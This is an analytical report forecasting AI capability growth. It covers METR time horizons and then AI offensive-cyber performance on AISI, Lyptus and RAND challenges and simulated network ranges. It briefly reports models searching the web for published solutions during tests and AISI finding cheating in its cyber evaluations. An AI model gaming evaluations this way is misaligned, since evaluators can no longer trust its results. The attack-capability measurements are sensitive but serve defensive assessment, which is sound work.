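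How the time horizon is defined can also make growth look faster. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines it as the longest task length at which a model is more reliable than METR's human testers. This horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. Both the model's and the humans' success rates fall as tasks get longer, so this horizon is the point where the two curves cross. If the curves have similar slopes, a small improvement in the model moves that point a long way. The measure usefully compares models with people directly, but many of the human failures had causes that don't apply to a model, so a model can be more reliable than the testers without being as capable as a motivated expert.

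### Reinforcement learning as a temporary boost

The main argument for a slowdown, made by some forecasters, is that the expansion of reinforcement learning (RL) gave progress a boost that can't last. In RL, a model attempts tasks and a program rewards the successful attempts. AI companies greatly expanded this training from 2024, around the time the trend steepened.

The argument depends on how much compute it takes to scale up RL. A company that uses 1% of its training compute for RL can increase that amount tenfold while raising its total compute by only 9%. The next tenfold increase almost doubles the total, and the one after that multiplies it by more than five. Once RL takes up a large share of training, it can grow only as fast as the company's total computing power. Horizons would then go back to doubling about every seven months.

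After two years of doubling every 3.5 months, time horizons are about 11 times as long as they would have been if they had doubled every seven months. This puts them two years ahead of the old trend, and they would keep that lead even if the doubling time returned to seven months.

Some evidence fits this account. Epoch AI found that progress accelerated on three measures, all focused mainly on programming and mathematics, which suit RL because answers are easy to check automatically. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a machine-learning benchmark that gives models no outside tools and is less similar to recent RL training. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

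Results from 2025 suggest that scaling up RL gave a smaller boost than some people expected. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had previously seen a reasonable case for scaled-up RL producing an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached a little over two hours. He estimated that horizons doubled every 135 days in 2025, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 historically. Progress was perhaps 50% faster than before, but large increases in RL had not produced very large jumps. If RL contributed less than the argument assumes, progress would also slow less when the expansion of RL ends.

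The timing also weakens the argument. Its supporters expected growth to start slowing in 2026 or 2027, but the November update shows horizons still doubling every 3.6 months. Growth could still slow in 2027, though by then automated research may have replaced RL as a source of faster progress.

The 80% horizon gives a weaker hint that growth has slowed. In the year between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon doubled about every three months, but the 80% horizon doubled only about every five. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to the 50% horizon, but they did not for these two models. METR also cautions that the 80% horizon is not a fully independent estimate, so a forecaster concerned with reliable work should treat the slower figure as a warning, not as a second measured trend.

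### Lewis's objection to the scale

All these arguments about speeding up and slowing down assume that the vertical axis measures capability. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no available axis measures it. On an interval scale, each extra unit stands for the same amount, just as a rise of one degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature wherever it starts. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call that person 50% better.

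Lewis applies the same reasoning to time horizons. The 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Opus 4.5 to 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If capability were proportional to the horizon, this update would have added more capability than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which Lewis considers implausible. On the 80% horizon, the increase is smaller but still 40% as large as everything before it.

A logarithmic scale removes both the oddity and the exponential growth. Lewis shows that each doubling of the horizon corresponds to about six more percentage points on METR's whole task set, because the tasks are spread over 16.7 doublings in length, from one second to 30 hours, and 100 points divided by 16.7 is about 6. If models' raw scores rise steadily, their horizons therefore grow exponentially. The Epoch Capabilities Index rises in a nearly straight line over the same years, and Lewis regards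 its chart and the time-horizon chart as essentially the same picture with different axes.

Lewis suggests that human psychology explains the relationship. The time a person needs for a task appears to rise exponentially as the task gets harder relative to their ability. A mathematics student might need hours for an exam problem that would take an untrained person weeks, but few people would say the student is hundreds of times as good at maths.

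Lewis also offers an explanation for the 2024 speed-up that doesn't require AI progress to have accelerated. METR's task set combines very short tasks (SWAA) with longer ones (HCAST). A long task requires many steps to go right in a row, so small differences between models have larger effects. For example, if a model's success rate on a single step rises from 90% to 95%, its success rate on a task that requires 20 such steps rises from 12% to 36%. Steady improvement could therefore look like an acceleration once models moved from the short tasks to the long ones.

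Something similar may have happened to the Epoch index. Many new benchmarks focused on mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning appeared from 2024 onwards, and Lewis found that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as the older ones. If both charts have the same flaw, their agreement does not independently confirm a speed-up in 2024. Lewis calls the evidence for this flaw far from conclusive.

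The explanation seems weakest for the most recent period. SWAA tasks take at most 30 seconds, and every record-setting model since GPT-4 has had a horizon of several minutes or more. The join between the two task sets might explain why growth looks faster since 2023 than before, but it less readily explains why METR's estimated doubling time falls from 131 days for models since 2023 to 89 days for models since 2024.

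Lewis accepts part of the case for time horizons. METR timed people independently of the AI results, so the close relationship between human time and AI success is a discovery about the tasks. Similar patterns appear in other domains. Time may also be the right unit, and people's intuitions may compress large differences in ability, as the eye compresses differences in brightness.

Equal units are also unnecessary for some purposes. The date on which models first complete half of a set of 160-hour tasks is the same whether the chart shows hours, logarithms or raw scores. Lewis's objection still affects predictions of that date, because a forecaster has to choose a scale on which to extend a straight line. Forecasters have some reason to trust METR's logarithmic scale, because the trend has stayed fairly straight on it for years. That record doesn't support claims that one model is "twice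 as capable" as another, or that capability itself is exploding.

### Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026

On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon that any model would have on METR's software tasks at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and the long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Cotra set a higher median of 24 hours because recent growth might be faster than that trend, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

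The forecast looked too low within weeks. In February, METR estimated a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, which had come out two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The correction in early March lowered the estimate to about 12 hours. On March 5, Cotra wrote that she no longer found it very plausible that agents would still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks in December. Her new guess was a horizon of more than 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

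In November, METR reported a time horizon of one working week, which lies between the January and March forecasts. It is about 1.7 times the January median and roughly equal to the 80th percentile, so the original range just about contained it. With a few weeks of the year left, the March guess is at least two and a half times the reported horizon. Both comparisons are approximate because METR changed its tasks in the meantime.

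The January forecast was too low mainly because Cotra gave the seven-month trend too much weight. The error in the March guess was probably its starting point. Going from 12 hours in February to 100 in December requires horizons to double every three and a half months, almost exactly the pace METR later reported. But the 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, and METR's rough correction for errors in task lengths lowered it to 7 hours 38 minutes. With the 3.6-month doubling time, that lower figure grows to 47 hours by the November update, while 12 hours grows to 74. A new record is more likely than other results to be an overestimate, so the fitted line's value on the starting date is a safer choice for *H*₀ than the latest model's score.

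## Time horizons for hacking tasks

METR's trend comes mostly from software and research tasks, so forecasting hacking ability requires separate measurements. Three studies have applied METR's method to offensive security, the work of finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems. Their recent data suggest that hacking horizons have doubled roughly every five months since 2024. The length of these horizons is much less certain than their growth rate. One model's horizon rose from about three hours to more than ten when testers allowed it more tokens.

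### Peters's first estimate

The earliest of the three was a hobby project by Sean Peters, a software engineer. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) recalls finding in June 2025 that the best models had a 50% horizon of six minutes and that this horizon was doubling about every five months.

Peters needed some very short tasks because early models could not do longer ones, so he wrote 200 terminal exercises that take an expert 1 to 30 seconds and added 162 exercises in turning plain English into commands. The longer tasks were capture-the-flag challenges: 100 from InterCode, 50 from a university competition and all 40 from Cybench. Each model had one attempt per task, with at most 15 tool calls on InterCode and 25 on the other challenges. Peters restricted the models' network access after catching them several times searching the web for published solutions.

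Peters did some of the shortest tasks himself and estimated times for the rest, since he had no professionals to time. He relied more on AI help with the estimates as the tasks got harder. Only Cybench had recorded human times (first solve times), and he used these as reference points when estimating the other challenges.

Relying on the fastest teams' times shortens the horizons in Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*. If a typical professional needs an hour for a challenge that the fastest team solves in six minutes, a six-minute horizon on Peters's scale is a one-hour horizon on METR's. Peters agreed with a reader that this could be a significant reason why his horizons were only about a tenth of METR's for software. He also suggested that hacking may be harder for models, because one wrong step can ruin an exploit and the target gives little feedback about what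 went wrong.

The fast human times could also distort the trend, because they affect only the challenges, not the terminal exercises that determine the oldest models' horizons. GPT-2 came out in November 2019 and o3 in April 2025. That is 65 months, or 13 doublings at five months each. If the newest horizons should be ten times as long, that adds 3.3 doublings and shortens the doubling time to four months.

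### Lyptus Research and the AI Security Institute

The hobby project led to Lyptus Research, a nonprofit in Australia. Its hacking study cost about $70,000, according to an update by Peters on the Manifund grant page *3 months career transition into AI safety research software engineering*. About $10,000 of that went to ten security professionals, whose work grounded the estimates of how long the tasks take humans.

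According to Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, Lyptus used all five of Peters's benchmarks and added CVE-Bench and CyberGym, which contain real vulnerabilities in real software. The additions fixed a weakness of the first study, whose long tasks were all competition puzzles. Lyptus found that time horizons doubled every 9.8 months for frontier models since 2019 and every 5.7 months for those since 2024. The two newest models, GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, had 50% horizons of 3.1 and 3.2 hours, above both trend lines. Lyptus's study grew out of Peters's project and reused his benchmarks, so it is a revision of his work rather than an independent check.

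The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) provides that check with its own suite of self-contained hacking tasks. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the others, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026.

| | Peters | Lyptus | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 552, from five benchmarks | 291, drawing on seven benchmarks | Its own suite, with tasks of up to 12 hours |
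| Human times | Estimates, plus first solve times for Cybench | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | Timed experts for over a third, expert estimates for the rest |
| Limit per attempt | 15 or 25 tool calls on the challenges | 2 million tokens | 2.5 million tokens |
| Success rate | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Doubling time | About 5 months since 2019 | 9.8 months since 2019, 5.7 since 2024 | 8 months (November 2025 estimate), 4.7 since late 2024 (February 2026 estimate) |

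### Why the estimates differ

The Lyptus and AISI horizons differ in length mainly because Lyptus uses a 50% success rate and AISI uses 80%. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, that becomes 33 minutes by February 2026, when Lyptus measured 3.2 hours. METR's 50% horizon was about four times its 80% horizon for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about ten times for Opus 4.6. Dividing Lyptus's 3.2 hours by those ratios gives an estimated 80% horizon of 19 to 48 minutes, and the 33 minutes extrapolated from AISI's figure is in the middle of that range.

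Peters's horizons are shorter than Lyptus's even at the same success rate. Tracing Lyptus's 5.7-month trend back from 3.1 hours gives a horizon of a little under an hour for April 2025, while Peters put the best models of that time at six minutes. The gap is partly due to starting from a model above Lyptus's trend line. Differences in the human times and the limits on each attempt probably explain much of the rest. Peters allowed 15 tool calls per attempt on InterCode, where Wei and colleagues found that a weaker model's success rate kept rising up to 40 rounds.

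The revision also narrowed the gap between time horizons for hacking and software tasks. Peters's hacking horizon was a tenth of METR's software horizon, but Lyptus's 3.2 hours for Opus 4.6 is more than a quarter of METR's 12 hours. Much of the original gap therefore probably came from how the horizons were measured.

Peters's doubling time since 2019 is about half of Lyptus's, largely because the two give GPT-2 very different horizons. Peters gave GPT-2 and GPT-3 zero on every capture-the-flag challenge without running the models, and his trend line implies a horizon of less than a tenth of a second for GPT-2, which is shorter than any task in his collection. Lyptus's chart starts with GPT-2 at about 30 seconds, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. GPT-2 could barely use a terminal, so the doubling times since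 2024 are a better basis for forecasting 2027.

AISI's two estimates are harder to reconcile, because the doubling time fell from eight months in November to 4.7 months in February. The institute had few models to fit, and even fewer in November. Leaving out one model at a time moved the February estimate only between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so no single model determined the result. This test doesn't measure how much the next release will change the trend, and the November estimate is far outside that range.

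METR's data support the faster figure. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's 80% time horizons since o1-preview, so hacking and software ability seem to have improved at a similar pace.

### What a token limit does to the horizon

The Decoder reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon in Lyptus's study was 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. Some summaries give the longer figure as Lyptus's best horizon, instead of three hours. Increasing the budget fivefold made the horizon 3.4 times as long. This is 1.8 doublings, equivalent to ten months of progress on Lyptus's recent trend.

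AISI's *More compute, more capability* (mid-2026) compared the human time for each task with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. Tokens rose nearly in proportion to human time. A one-minute task took thousands of tokens and an hour-long task took millions, while a week-long task would take billions. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This hardly affects the results of an old model that would fail those tasks anyway, but it can hide most of what a new model can do.

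*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) draws on tests in which AISI gave ten models up to 50 million tokens on each of 71 hacking tasks, with five attempts per task. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when given at least 10 million tokens. They were told whether each answer was correct and could try again if it was wrong, an advantage that an intruder in a company's network often lacks.

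AISI estimated the frontier's 80% horizon at roughly two hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. The sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings, or about 13 months of progress at February's doubling time of 4.7 months. The trend for models released over the previous year was also about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the February trend steepened by the same proportion, its doubling time would fall to about 2.9 months.

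AISI keeps the lower limit partly because, without it, success rates on the suite are too high for the institute to calculate a horizon. The limit also keeps old and new models comparable, but only in that each gets the same number of tokens. Token prices have been falling, so an attacker with a fixed amount of money can buy more tokens every year. A forecaster who wants to know what attackers could do should use the high-budget horizon for the starting level and treat the doubling time at 2.5 million tokens as a cautious estimate of the pace.

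AISI found that newer models, even with extra tokens, did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the suite. A longer time horizon reflects average performance across a suite, so models may not have improved at a particular kind of attack.

### Projecting the February 2026 trend

The February trend allows a simple test. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes in September 2025 is the starting point, and Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out seven months later, in April 2026. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the forecast for April is

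$$16 \times 2^{7/4.7} \approx 45 \text{ minutes}$$

The older eight-month doubling time gives a forecast of 29 minutes. AISI's later figure of roughly two hours, at the same success rate and token limit, is 2.7 times the February trend's forecast and four times the older trend's. On the February trend, horizons would have reached two hours in November 2026, almost seven months later than they did.

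This is a rough comparison. Sonnet 4.5 may have been above or below the trend, and AISI fitted its curves somewhat differently in the later analysis. AISI's results are also for a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one it first tested in April. Moving the date to May raises the forecast only to 52 minutes, still less than half the result.

The real jump may have been larger. Mythos Preview solved all six of the suite's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, within the 2.5-million-token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of the six, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. An 80% horizon of two hours looks low for these models, but we can't tell how much higher it should be from six tasks when only a few have human completion times.

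AISI's result is unlikely to be a fluke of its test suite. The two models came from different companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and Epoch AI, using its separate index of hacking benchmarks, also put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend.

### Forecasting after a jump

A jump above the trend can mean three things for the next forecast. The new models may be early arrivals on the old line, which later models will rejoin. Progress may continue at the old pace from a higher level. Or the pace itself may have changed. Going from 16 minutes to two hours in seven months takes 2.9 doublings, or one every 2.4 months. The three readings give very different 80% horizons for December 2026, all with 2.5 million tokens:

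| Assumption after April 2026 | Horizon in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| The frontier returns to the February trend line | 2.4 hours |
| It keeps its lead and doubles every 4.7 months | 6.5 hours |
| It doubles every 2.4 months | 20 hours |

The middle forecast is the safest central estimate, and the other two make a reasonable range. The 2.4-month pace rests on only two points, and the second is a record. AISI's suite could not confirm the highest forecast, because its longest task takes 12 hours. In May, the institute said it was unclear whether the jump was isolated or part of a faster trend.

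AISI does not appear to have published a newer hacking horizon in autumn 2026. Its latest evidence comes from a different kind of test, in which two new models broke into its hardest simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, describes "a rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". No formula converts that result into hours, but it makes the lowest forecast, in which horizons barely grow after April, hard to believe.

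How soon a jump matters for defenders also depends on how quickly other developers catch up. Mythos Preview was available only to selected users, whereas anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Lyptus found that the open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier. In July 2026, AISI measured a gap of 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released through most of 2025. But AISI matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, both released before the April jump. If that jump depended on something other developers can't easily copy, open models could take longer than seven months to match Mythos Preview.

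## From single hacking challenges to simulated company networks

Hacking time horizons are measured on self-contained challenges, each with one target and one answer. An intruder in a company's network faces a long series of such problems and must work out which are worth solving. AISI tests this with cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent must link many steps into a complete attack. Models that score higher on single challenges have mostly done better on ranges too. However, challenge scores rose fairly smoothly, while models went abruptly from never completing attacks on ranges to often completing them, and on the hardest range to always completing them.

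### What a range adds

On a cyber range, the agent explores the network, gains access to one machine, uses what it finds there to reach the next, and continues until it controls the target. A login found on the second machine may not be useful until the tenth, hours later. The agent therefore has to record what it finds and recognise when an earlier discovery becomes useful.

Wrong turns also set an agent back further than in a single challenge. Many of the machines and files on a network don't help an agent reach its goal, and an agent that misreads the result of one step will base its next steps on that mistake. The system in *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) includes a separate component that compares each command's output with a success criterion to determine whether the agent continues, tries again or stops, but this check can still pass a step that failed.

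Irregular, a company that tests models' hacking abilities, built multi-step scenarios from real incidents. Its *CyScenarioBench* reports that models commonly do well at separate tasks, such as analysing a network or writing code, but fail when they have to put the tasks in order or fix their own mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes similar weaknesses in older models on single challenges. Those models lost track of their situation, recovered badly from failures and planned poorly over long periods, so a larger token budget rarely helped them.

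Ranges are slow to build. By May 2026, AISI had only two, too few to estimate a time horizon from.

### Seven models on two ranges

AISI calls its simulated company network The Last Ones. A complete attack takes 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. The other range, Cooling Tower, simulates an industrial control system, and a complete attack on it takes seven steps. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports how seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 performed on both. The table shows results for the oldest and newest of these models on The Last Ones, along with later results from AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

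| Model | Token budget | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

Each generation of models got further than the one before on the same budget. More tokens helped as well. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million improved results by up to 59%, and the person running the agent needed no technical skill to get that gain. The number of steps rose in proportion to the logarithm of the budget, with no sign of a plateau:

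$$\text{steps} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{tokens})$$

For Opus 4.6, *b* is about 6.2, the difference between 16 steps and 9.8. Each doubling of the budget therefore adds about 1.9 steps. If that continued, Opus 4.6 would need around 38 billion tokens to average 32 steps, or 380 times the largest budget AISI gave it. The lack of a plateau therefore doesn't mean that an attacker could complete the attack with any model just by buying more tokens. Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones within 100 million tokens because it was a better model.

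A test with a small token budget can still miss a model's ability to finish an attack. AISI found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. At the 2.5 million tokens AISI uses for its time horizons, the range would not have distinguished a model that can finish the attack from one that can't.

The share of steps completed also overstates how much of the work an agent has done. In the seven-model study, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. Those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack, or 43%. The remaining ten would take almost three times as long each, on average. The 14-hour total is uncertain, since AISI later estimated 20 hours.

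On Cooling Tower, the most recent models in the study completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 of the seven steps, and none got past the third. The number of steps therefore doesn't show which range is harder.

### The first complete attacks

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. On average, its attempts got as far as the best single run in the earlier study. The seven failed attempts must have averaged about 18 steps. If the model had been equally likely to fail at every step, they would have averaged about 12, so the later steps, which take people longer, were probably also harder for the model.

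Little in the range results suggested that this would happen so soon. Assuming that GPT-4o would have done no better with a budget of 100 million tokens, the average at that budget rose from 1.7 steps to 16 in the 18 months to February 2026. At that pace, the next six steps would have taken seven or eight months, but they took two. If the extra tokens would have helped GPT-4o, the earlier pace was slower and the jump was larger.

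Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower in April. AISI points out that the model got stuck on the office-computer part of the range, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

A newer version of the same model did better within weeks. AISI reported in May that it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models could easily be chance, but no model had completed the Cooling Tower range before. A forecaster who dates progress by model names alone would miss this improvement because it came without a new release.

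These two ranges are easy targets because the agent starts with access to the network, the defences are weak, nobody responds to the attack, and the agent loses nothing by setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once someone had given it access.

### Zero Energy

Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months building a much harder range, Zero Energy. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber security agency, reviewed the design. The results came out on December 1, 2026.

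AISI's hardened cyber range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, describes three separately administered parts, for general systems, management systems and research. The protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and software that looks for attacks on individual machines. The agent starts with a connection to the network but no login, and is told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

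AISI had planted a route for the agent to find on the earlier ranges but not on Zero Energy, so the agent could not assume that a solution existed, just as it could not in real work.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

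EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure fault. Even if that run counted as a failure, the success rate would be 92%. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The way the models succeeded is as informative as their success rate. Zorz reports that they tested hypotheses about the defended services, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior on its earlier ranges. This kind of work is closer to research than to following a known procedure, and single challenges with a planted weakness test it least.

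The result surprised even the people who built the range. Constantin quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as writing that they had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". Few forecasters were better placed to judge, since AISI had years of challenge scores, its own time horizons and the results from two earlier ranges.

### How far the Zero Energy result reaches

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. The public models would refuse to help an ordinary user carry out such an attack, but that doesn't weaken the evidence about what the models can do.

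More importantly, an error in the range's router let the models reach protected internal systems from their starting machine without first breaking into the outer ones. The test is therefore much weaker evidence about breaking in from outside than AISI intended. But internal access was clearly not enough by itself, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on Zero Energy every time, presumably with the same error available to it. Zero Energy's internal defences were also far stronger than those in The Last Ones, which also starts from inside a network.

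The error also shows why cheating is hard to define on a hacking test. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Finding an unintended hole is part of the skill on a range, and real networks contain router errors too, whereas using a hole in the test environment to solve a maths problem is plainly a shortcut around the task. Calling the runs failures would make little sense, but they are not evidence that the models could have got through the outer defences.

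The largest gap is the lack of defenders. The detection software ran automatically, but no person or AI investigated its alerts or removed the intruder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* argues that evaluations should include active defenders, and AISI had said in April that it planned ranges with real-time incident response.

Defenders who respond to attacks could change these results considerably. Suppose, for illustration, that they have a 10% chance each hour of noticing the intruder and shutting it out. An attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would then succeed about 1% of the time. One that takes GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours would succeed 20% of the time, and one as short as that model's fastest run would succeed 57% of the time. Two models that both score 100% on an undefended range could therefore have very different success rates on a defended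 one. However, an agent that moves slowly to avoid attention might do better than one that hurries.

Other limitations of the test may make its results overstate or understate what the models could do on a real network. The attack was easier because AISI turned off a Windows feature that protects stored login details, which did not work well on the simulated machines, and because the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or the old, forgotten systems found in most companies. A cloud-based network would demand different skills, but careless users and forgotten systems often help an intruder. According to Zorz, AISI also expects that better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance could improve the models' results.

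The NCSC responded on the day AISI published. In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), it wrote that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". The agency called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026), and advised organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install security updates within hours.

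That advice is sensible, but the Zero Energy result is only indirect evidence for it. Exposing fewer systems makes it harder to get in, but the router error let the models skip that stage. The range was also missing recent updates, so we can't tell from the test whether fast patching would have stopped them. The pace of change is a stronger reason to act now. GPT-5.6 Sol dates from June, and by late September AISI was already publishing other tests of GPT-6 Astra.

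### Whether single challenges predicted the range results

In spring 2026 AISI tested several models on both single hacking challenges and simulated company networks, called ranges. The scores on expert-level challenges come from Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, and the range results come from each model's first round of testing.

| Model | Expert-level challenges solved | Complete attacks on The Last Ones |
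|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 68.6% | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% | 2 of 10 |

Scores on the challenges separated the two models that could finish the attack from the one that could not. They did not rank the top two correctly, but the differences between those two are too small to mean much on either test. AISI's April report put Mythos Preview at 73% on expert-level challenges, which would place it ahead of GPT-5.5.

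Multiplying challenge scores doesn't reliably predict how often an agent will complete a whole attack. If each of the 32 steps were as hard as an expert-level challenge, where Mythos Preview's success rate is 68.6%, and it had one try at each, it would finish about once in 170,000 attempts (0.686³²). It finished 3 times in 10, equivalent to a 96.3% success rate per step. Most steps must be much easier than an expert-level challenge, and an agent in a simulated network can go back and try something else.

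Lewis's point that small gains per step have large effects on long tasks helps explain the sudden jumps. To go from completing a task in 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10, a model only has to raise its success rate per step from 96.3% to 98.4%. That change would barely show up in a test of single skills.

Forecasts based on time horizons are closer, though they were too optimistic. AISI estimated an 80% horizon of 14 hours with 50 million tokens. If the odds of success fall with task length as they do in METR's data, this implies a success rate of 74% to 77% on a 20-hour attack. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded 60% of the time, which is compatible with the forecast. GPT-5.5 succeeded only 30% of the time, a result that would have less than a 1% chance of occurring if the forecast were right. The range runs also had twice as many tokens, which should have helped. Linking the steps of an attack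 therefore seems to make it harder than its length alone would predict, at least for GPT-5.5.

Mythos Preview had a perfect record on AISI's longest challenges but failed Cooling Tower in 7 of 10 attempts.

The closest comparison for the models in the Zero Energy test comes from Irregular, which tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on its own tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on its multi-step scenarios rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. That is a large improvement, but much smaller than the change from no successes to 11 out of 11 in the Zero Energy test.

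Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference. Eleven successes in 11 runs suggest a true success rate of at least 76%, with 95% confidence. If the log-odds of success on Zero Energy had risen only as much as on Irregular's scenarios, GPT-5.6 Sol should have succeeded about 45% of the time. A model with that success rate would have about a 5% chance of failing five times in a row. So even a forecast based on a benchmark of linked steps would have underestimated the change.

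A perfect range score also doesn't mean that a model has mastered the individual skills. In Irregular's tests on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard and none in the top category. An agent can take over a network by any route that works, but a challenge requires it to solve a specific problem.

Challenge scores are therefore more useful for identifying which models might be able to complete an attack than for predicting when one will. Partial progress on a cyber range gives better warning than the number of complete attacks. Two months before another model completed The Last Ones, Opus 4.6 was averaging half its steps but had not completed it in any attempt. Once models succeed every time, as on Zero Energy, improvement can still be measured by the time and cost of each attack, both of which fell by more than 60% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

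## How hacking agents perform on live systems

Tests on real software and networks include much of what simulated networks leave out, but their results are harder to interpret. People usually helped the agent or restricted it, and outside a study nobody records every failed attempt.

### Challenges that people had failed

RAND made a fairly controlled comparison by giving the same artificial hacking challenges first to people and later to agents. The people included novices and technically skilled users, who had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025. RAND found that the chatbots made no statistically significant difference, and almost nobody solved the harder challenges. In 2026 it ran Claude Code, a coding agent, on the same challenges, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The prompts contained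 no real hacking knowledge, and people stepped in only when a process froze.

The later test used models about eight months newer and an agent that ran its own commands, whereas in the earlier test a person worked from a chatbot's advice. Running the August 2025 models as agents would show how much of the earlier failure came from relying on a person to carry out the advice. Some of the times and costs may be too low, because one model built on progress that another had left on the target.

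When a result is credited to an AI, it can be hard to tell how much people contributed. In October 2025, the company Alias Robotics entered its agent in a 48-hour contest on the security of industrial systems, against more than 1,000 teams. The agent led between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth with 32 of 34 challenges solved, although its developers stopped it halfway through. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes the run as "not fully autonomous". People fetched the challenges, submitted the answers and gave the agent small hints, and the team also used every hint the organisers offered. However, the manual steps slowed the agent down in the first hour.

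### Known flaws in real software

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on real programs, run on isolated machines, instead of artificial puzzles. It uses 1,507 flaws that developers had already found and fixed in 188 software projects. For each flaw, the agent gets the code from before the fix and a short description, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. An automated check then runs the input on the old and fixed versions. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the fixed one doesn't, so triggering a different bug doesn't count.

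The best agents of 2025 succeeded on about 20% of the flaws. GPT-5 scored 7.7% without extended reasoning and 22% with it. Models specially trained to repair software scored 2% or less, so their skill at repair did not carry over to this task.

Wang and colleagues cite research in which human experts needed about five hours to reproduce a known flaw from a public report. GPT-5's 50% time horizon on METR's tasks was a little over two hours, so a success rate well below half is roughly what a forecaster would have expected.

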